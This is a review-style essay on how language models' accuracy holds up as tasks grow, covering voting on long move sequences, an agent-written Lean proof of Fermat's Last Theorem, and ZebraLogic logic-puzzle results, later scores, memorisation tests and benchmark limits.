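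Voting only works if the votes don't share the same mistakes. In two trials on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, but in the full run one move needed 18 rounds of voting. A single move that the model usually got wrong could have made the whole run fail. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with its running totals. One likely reason is that the votes in their study all drew on the same long history, including its mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a short prompt with a position that had already won a vote.

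The model received no feedback from an outside program on whether a move was right. But the team supplied the strategy and divided it into single moves, and a program tracked the position. The experiment is strong evidence that errors in carrying out a plan need not accumulate, but it leaves open whether a model can find the plan.

### A long proof with a checker

Mathematical proof is a harder test of both abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Dozens of agents running one of its models took 11 days to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them, in 13 million lines of code.

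Without checking, by the arithmetic of Proposition 4.1, even if only one theorem in 10,000 had a faulty proof, the chance that all 29,500 were sound would be about 5%. LeCun's per-token version gives a far smaller chance, because the agents wrote about six billion tokens. But Lean rejects faulty proofs, and the agents can then try again. The ε that matters for the result is therefore the rate of errors that get past Lean, not the model's overall error rate. Errors that Lean catches use extra time and computing power.

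Lean checks proofs but does not find them or choose the intermediate theorems, so its use is a reason to trust the result but does not explain how the agents reached it. The agents also needed help with organisation. Early attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, and a researcher occasionally told them what to work on next.

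Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, removed the platform and the researcher. They gave 1,000 agents general tools, including a shared database, and appointed one agent to lead the rest. The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and a seventh of the length. Much of the high-level plan was already in place, because the agents started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones toward the theorem. But they still had to fill in very long stretches between milestones, which takes far more than following a fixed strategy one move at a time.

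Human mathematicians depend on outside checks too. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the theorem in June 1993, and two months later a reviewer's question revealed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and succeeded with an approach he had earlier discarded. Solving a logic grid puzzle needs less outside help, because the solver can check a finished grid against the clues and go back if one fails.

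## How accuracy falls as logic puzzles grow in ZebraLogic

A language model working alone has to do this checking and backtracking in its own text. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin and colleagues measured how well models do this as the puzzles grow. They generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 in each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes (2×2) to six houses with six attributes (6×6).

The generator removes surplus clues, and a solver checks after each removal that only one grid still fits. The generator removes simple clues, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3", more often, so the harder kinds tend to remain. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average.

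### Two measures of difficulty

The first measure is the *search space*, the number of ways to fill the grid before reading any clue. With N houses and M attributes it is (N!)^M, which gives 216 for a 3×3 grid and about 1.4 × 10^17 for a 6×6 grid. The number of houses affects the search space more than the number of attributes. A grid with three houses and four attributes can be filled in 1,296 ways, while one with four houses and three attributes can be filled in 13,824, although both have twelve cells. Lin and colleagues sort the puzzles by search space into four groups: Small (under 1,000, 320 puzzles), Medium (under a million, 280 puzzles), Large (under ten billion, 200 puzzles) and X-Large (ten billion or more, 200 puzzles).

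The second measure comes from Z3, a widely used automatic solver. A *Z3 conflict* occurs when a guess leads to a contradiction and the solver has to backtrack. Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on every puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by forward deduction alone.

The two measures can disagree because the size of the search space does not depend on the clues. Two 6×6 puzzles have the same search space even if one has clues that give most people's positions directly and the other has clues that mostly place one person somewhere to the left of another. The number of conflicts depends on the clues but also on Z3, and a solver that drew more conclusions before guessing would hit fewer dead ends. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) introduces ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of puzzles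 with search spaces broadly similar to the originals but much higher conflict counts.

Neither measure separates the difficulty of the logic from the length of the puzzle. Larger grids have more clues to read and more cells to fill, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. A solver that got each cell right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 92% of 2×2 grids but only 48% of 6×6 grids.

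### The curse of complexity

| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

Lin and colleagues call this fall the "curse of complexity". Most models failed nearly every puzzle with more than about ten million possible fillings or 20 conflicts. The overall scores don't show how abrupt the fall is, because almost a third of the puzzles are Small. Of the 326 puzzles that Llama 3.1 405B solved, 260 were Small.

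The two reasoning models, R1 and o1, did far better, but they also lost more than half their accuracy between Medium and X-Large puzzles. The comparison slightly favours o1, because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result.

### What helped and what did not

Larger models improved mostly on the easier puzzles. Llama 3.1 405B, with about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version, solved many more Medium puzzles but still almost no Large ones. Lin and colleagues also tried several ways of using more computation on each answer with GPT-4o, and compared the results with o1-preview, an early version of o1.

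| Method | All | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to check its answer | 33.0% | 82.2% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 128 answers | 37.6% | 84.7% | 32.1% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, best of 128 answers, chosen by an oracle | 69.1% | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |

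The oracle has the solution and picks the right answer if any of the 128 is right. For these puzzles, a short program could do the same without being given the solution, because each puzzle has only one and a finished grid is easy to check against the clues. The usual substitutes for an oracle did much worse. Voting with 32 answers worked as well as voting with 128, and a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, reached only 33.9%.

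Even with an oracle, extra attempts helped GPT-4o less than they would have if each had the same independent chance of success. With a 2.5% chance per attempt on every Large puzzle, 128 attempts would solve about 96% of them, but GPT-4o solved 49%. It must have had almost no chance per attempt on many puzzles and a much better chance on a few.

The checking prompt told GPT-4o that its answer might be wrong and asked it to correct any mistakes. A second round of checking brought the score back down to 32.1%. When the prompt instead told GPT-4o truthfully whether its answer was wrong, the score rose only to 34.8%. GPT-4o gained so little from knowing when its answer was wrong that its main difficulty must have been finding a better one.

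Long reasoning made the largest difference. GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning per puzzle, while o1-preview produced about 5,350, which OpenAI hides from users. GPT-4o's 128 attempts add up to about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, thirteen times as many as o1-preview used, but they solved slightly fewer puzzles. The models also differ in training, so length is not the whole explanation. But a single long attempt has an advantage over many short ones because later steps can use and correct earlier ones.

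On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview spent about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. The number of tokens levelled off above 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity at its current size. However, a tendency to stop learned in training, or a limit set by OpenAI, would produce the same pattern.

They also read the explanations that o1 gave with its answers. On larger puzzles these were often incomplete, and sometimes wrong, even when the answer was right. In one example, o1 ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and concluded that he must be in house 3, without mentioning house 2. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes guess. The gaps are a good reason to distrust the explanations, but weak evidence about how o1 found its answers, because o1 writes the explanation after its hidden reasoning. ChatGPT's summaries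 of that reasoning did show o1 noticing contradictions and returning to the clues.

### Whether the limit is inherent

Lin and colleagues blame the drop in accuracy on both inherent constraints and too little computation when answering. Both explanations fit their results, since o1 used more computation and still failed on most X-Large puzzles. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If models fail because they lack computation, or training in how to use it, later models should do better on the same puzzles.

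The results in ZebraLogic already indicated that the levelling-off in hidden tokens did not limit accuracy. The full version of o1 and o1-preview both used roughly 5,000 hidden tokens per puzzle, but o1 solved 42.5% of the X-Large puzzles and o1-preview solved 17.0%. Taking the best of three runs is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Lin and colleagues also note that the puzzles are *NP-complete*. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every puzzle of this kind would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist. The number of reasoning tokens a model needs may therefore grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. This claim is about how the work grows as puzzles get larger without limit, and it applies equally to Z3 and to people, so it does not explain failure on a 6×6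 grid. At o1-preview's rate of 400 tokens per conflict, a puzzle with 50 conflicts would take about 20,000 tokens, which is less than some developers now allow for one answer.

People also take longer to solve larger puzzles, but Lin's own solving times grew much less than the search space. From a 2×2 to a 4×4 grid, the number of possible fillings rises from 4 to 331,776, while his time rose 40 to 60 times. If the limit is a lasting one, accuracy should fall even when the solver can take as long as it needs, and the experiments with GPT-4o and o1-preview did not test this.

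### Scores since the paper

The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), with 235 billion parameters, can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, which allows a direct comparison. In May 2025 it solved 80.3% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with that phase and 37.7% without it. In July, Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops these models, released a version without the phase and reported a score of 95.0%. The new model can still write out its steps in its answer, and the developers recommend allowing 16,384 tokens for its output. It is unclear how much of the gain came from longer answers and how much from better training.

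By September 2025, several reasoning models had passed 90%. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports 97.5% for Qwen's reasoning model, 96.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 95.5% for Meituan's own model, 94.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 92.7% for GPT-5. Scores varied much more among models without a reasoning phase. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) lists 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% for GPT-4.1.

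These reports do not divide the scores by puzzle size, but a high overall score implies a minimum score for each size. A model that scored 97.5% overall failed 25 puzzles. Even if all 25 were X-Large, it solved at least 87.5% of that group, twice o1's share. Within the sizes that Lin and colleagues chose, the steep fall in accuracy had largely disappeared by the end of the year they published the paper.

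Their doubts about model size have held up better. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, limiting each answer to 4,096 tokens. Because it was better trained, it solved 66.1% of the puzzles, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which is a hundred times larger. It solved 48% of the Large puzzles.

### What a high score proves

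The 1,000 puzzles are public, and researchers still use them. *ARBOR* (2026), for example, uses all of them to locate errors in long reasoning. Developers may have trained on these puzzles, deliberately or by accident, and can also easily generate similar ones. The study that introduced ZebraLogic-Hard trained its models on 30,000 similar puzzles.

Training on logic puzzles can produce a skill that only partly transfers to similar puzzles. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system of two language models linked through their internal activations. After training on about 400,000 generated puzzles, the system solved 93.2% of new puzzles from the same generator but only 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, which require the same kind of logic but have different formatting and different categories of items.

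A cruder problem is that a model may recall a particular puzzle. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested for this with a benchmark called Mystery-Zebra. They took two famous puzzles whose solutions appear on many websites and replaced the items without changing the logic. GPT-4o filled in one of the original grids almost perfectly. When they replaced every category, or swapped each item for another of the same kind, such as azure for yellow, its accuracy fell close to 20% of cells, which is what random placement achieves with five houses. Both puzzles are 5×5, a size that ZebraLogic counts as X-Large and at which GPT-4o normally fails, so memory is a good explanation for its near-perfect score on the original. DeepSeek-R1 handled one or two replaced categories, but its accuracy also fell when more were replaced. The individual scores are noisy because there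 were only three versions of each change, but the overall decline is clear.

Mystery-Zebra also includes 4,250 new puzzles, up to 7×7, at twelve levels of clue difficulty. Beyer and Reed tested six open models on them. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, filled 57% of cells correctly at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. None was a reasoning model, so these results are weak evidence of how the models that now score above 90% on ZebraLogic would do.

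Irrelevant information also makes puzzles harder without enlarging them. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) added irrelevant clues, such as one saying that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. Adding five of these lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 15 ± 7 percentage points on Danish puzzles about four open sandwiches with five attributes each. It solved 42% of them, compared with 88% of ZebraLogic's Large group. This 46-point gap is much larger than the 15-point effect, although Bruun and Smart write that the irrelevant clues can fully explain it. The comparison is rough because their puzzles also use more types of clue and ZebraLogic's Large group mixes five sizes. Switching from sandwiches to houses or from Danish to English made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that o3-mini relied on familiar wording.

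Skill at logic grid puzzles may not carry over to other puzzles of placement and elimination. In the LongCat-Flash-Thinking comparison, the two models with the highest ZebraLogic scores, Qwen's and DeepSeek's, solved 2% and 1% of a set of challenging sudoku, while o3 solved 70%. Even if those sudoku are harder, difficulty alone cannot explain why o3 did so much better on them after scoring lower on ZebraLogic. A ZebraLogic score of 97% is good evidence that a model can solve new puzzles of this type and size, but much weaker evidence that it can reason under constraints in general.

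### When a collapse comes from the test

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers, started a similar argument in June 2025. The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles they could enlarge step by step, including the Towers of Hanoi. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail at larger puzzle sizes than ordinary models but have the same fundamental limits.

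*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to flaws in the test. It mainly objects that models ran out of room to write the answer, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The last point is especially strong for the Towers of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but the rule for choosing them stays the same. Meyerson and colleagues later had a small model produce a million correct moves by giving it that rule and asking for one move at a time.

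These objections apply less to ZebraLogic. A solver has confirmed that every puzzle has a solution, and the longest answer is a grid of 36 cells. GPT-4o's responses in 2025 averaged a few hundred tokens, so it did not reach its output limit. It failed on the larger puzzles because it did not carry out the search they needed.

Experiments by Skaisgiris and colleagues show that the accuracy of reasoning models depends heavily on how many tokens they can write. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters solved none of the Large or X-Large puzzles, while its ordinary counterpart solved 55% of the Large ones and 6.5% of the X-Large ones. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning confused the model. A simpler explanation is that the limit cut it off before it finished. In another experiment, the same model only had to translate the clues into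 a formal language, and a conventional solver then worked out the answer. It still got no X-Large puzzles right with 4,096 tokens, but with a limit of 30,720 it got 67% of a group of even larger ones right.

Those larger puzzles come from ZebraExtreme, a new set of 400 with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes. Without a solver, the best model got 1.25% of them right, even with the higher limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored zero because it used up its tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer, so we can't tell how it would have done with more. It got 84.75% right when it translated the clues for the solver and could revise its translation after an error. It evidently understood most of the clues but could not finish the search in 30,000 tokens. All the models in this test had between 20 and 30 billion parameters, so it remains unknown how the strongest models of 2026 would do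 on such puzzles.
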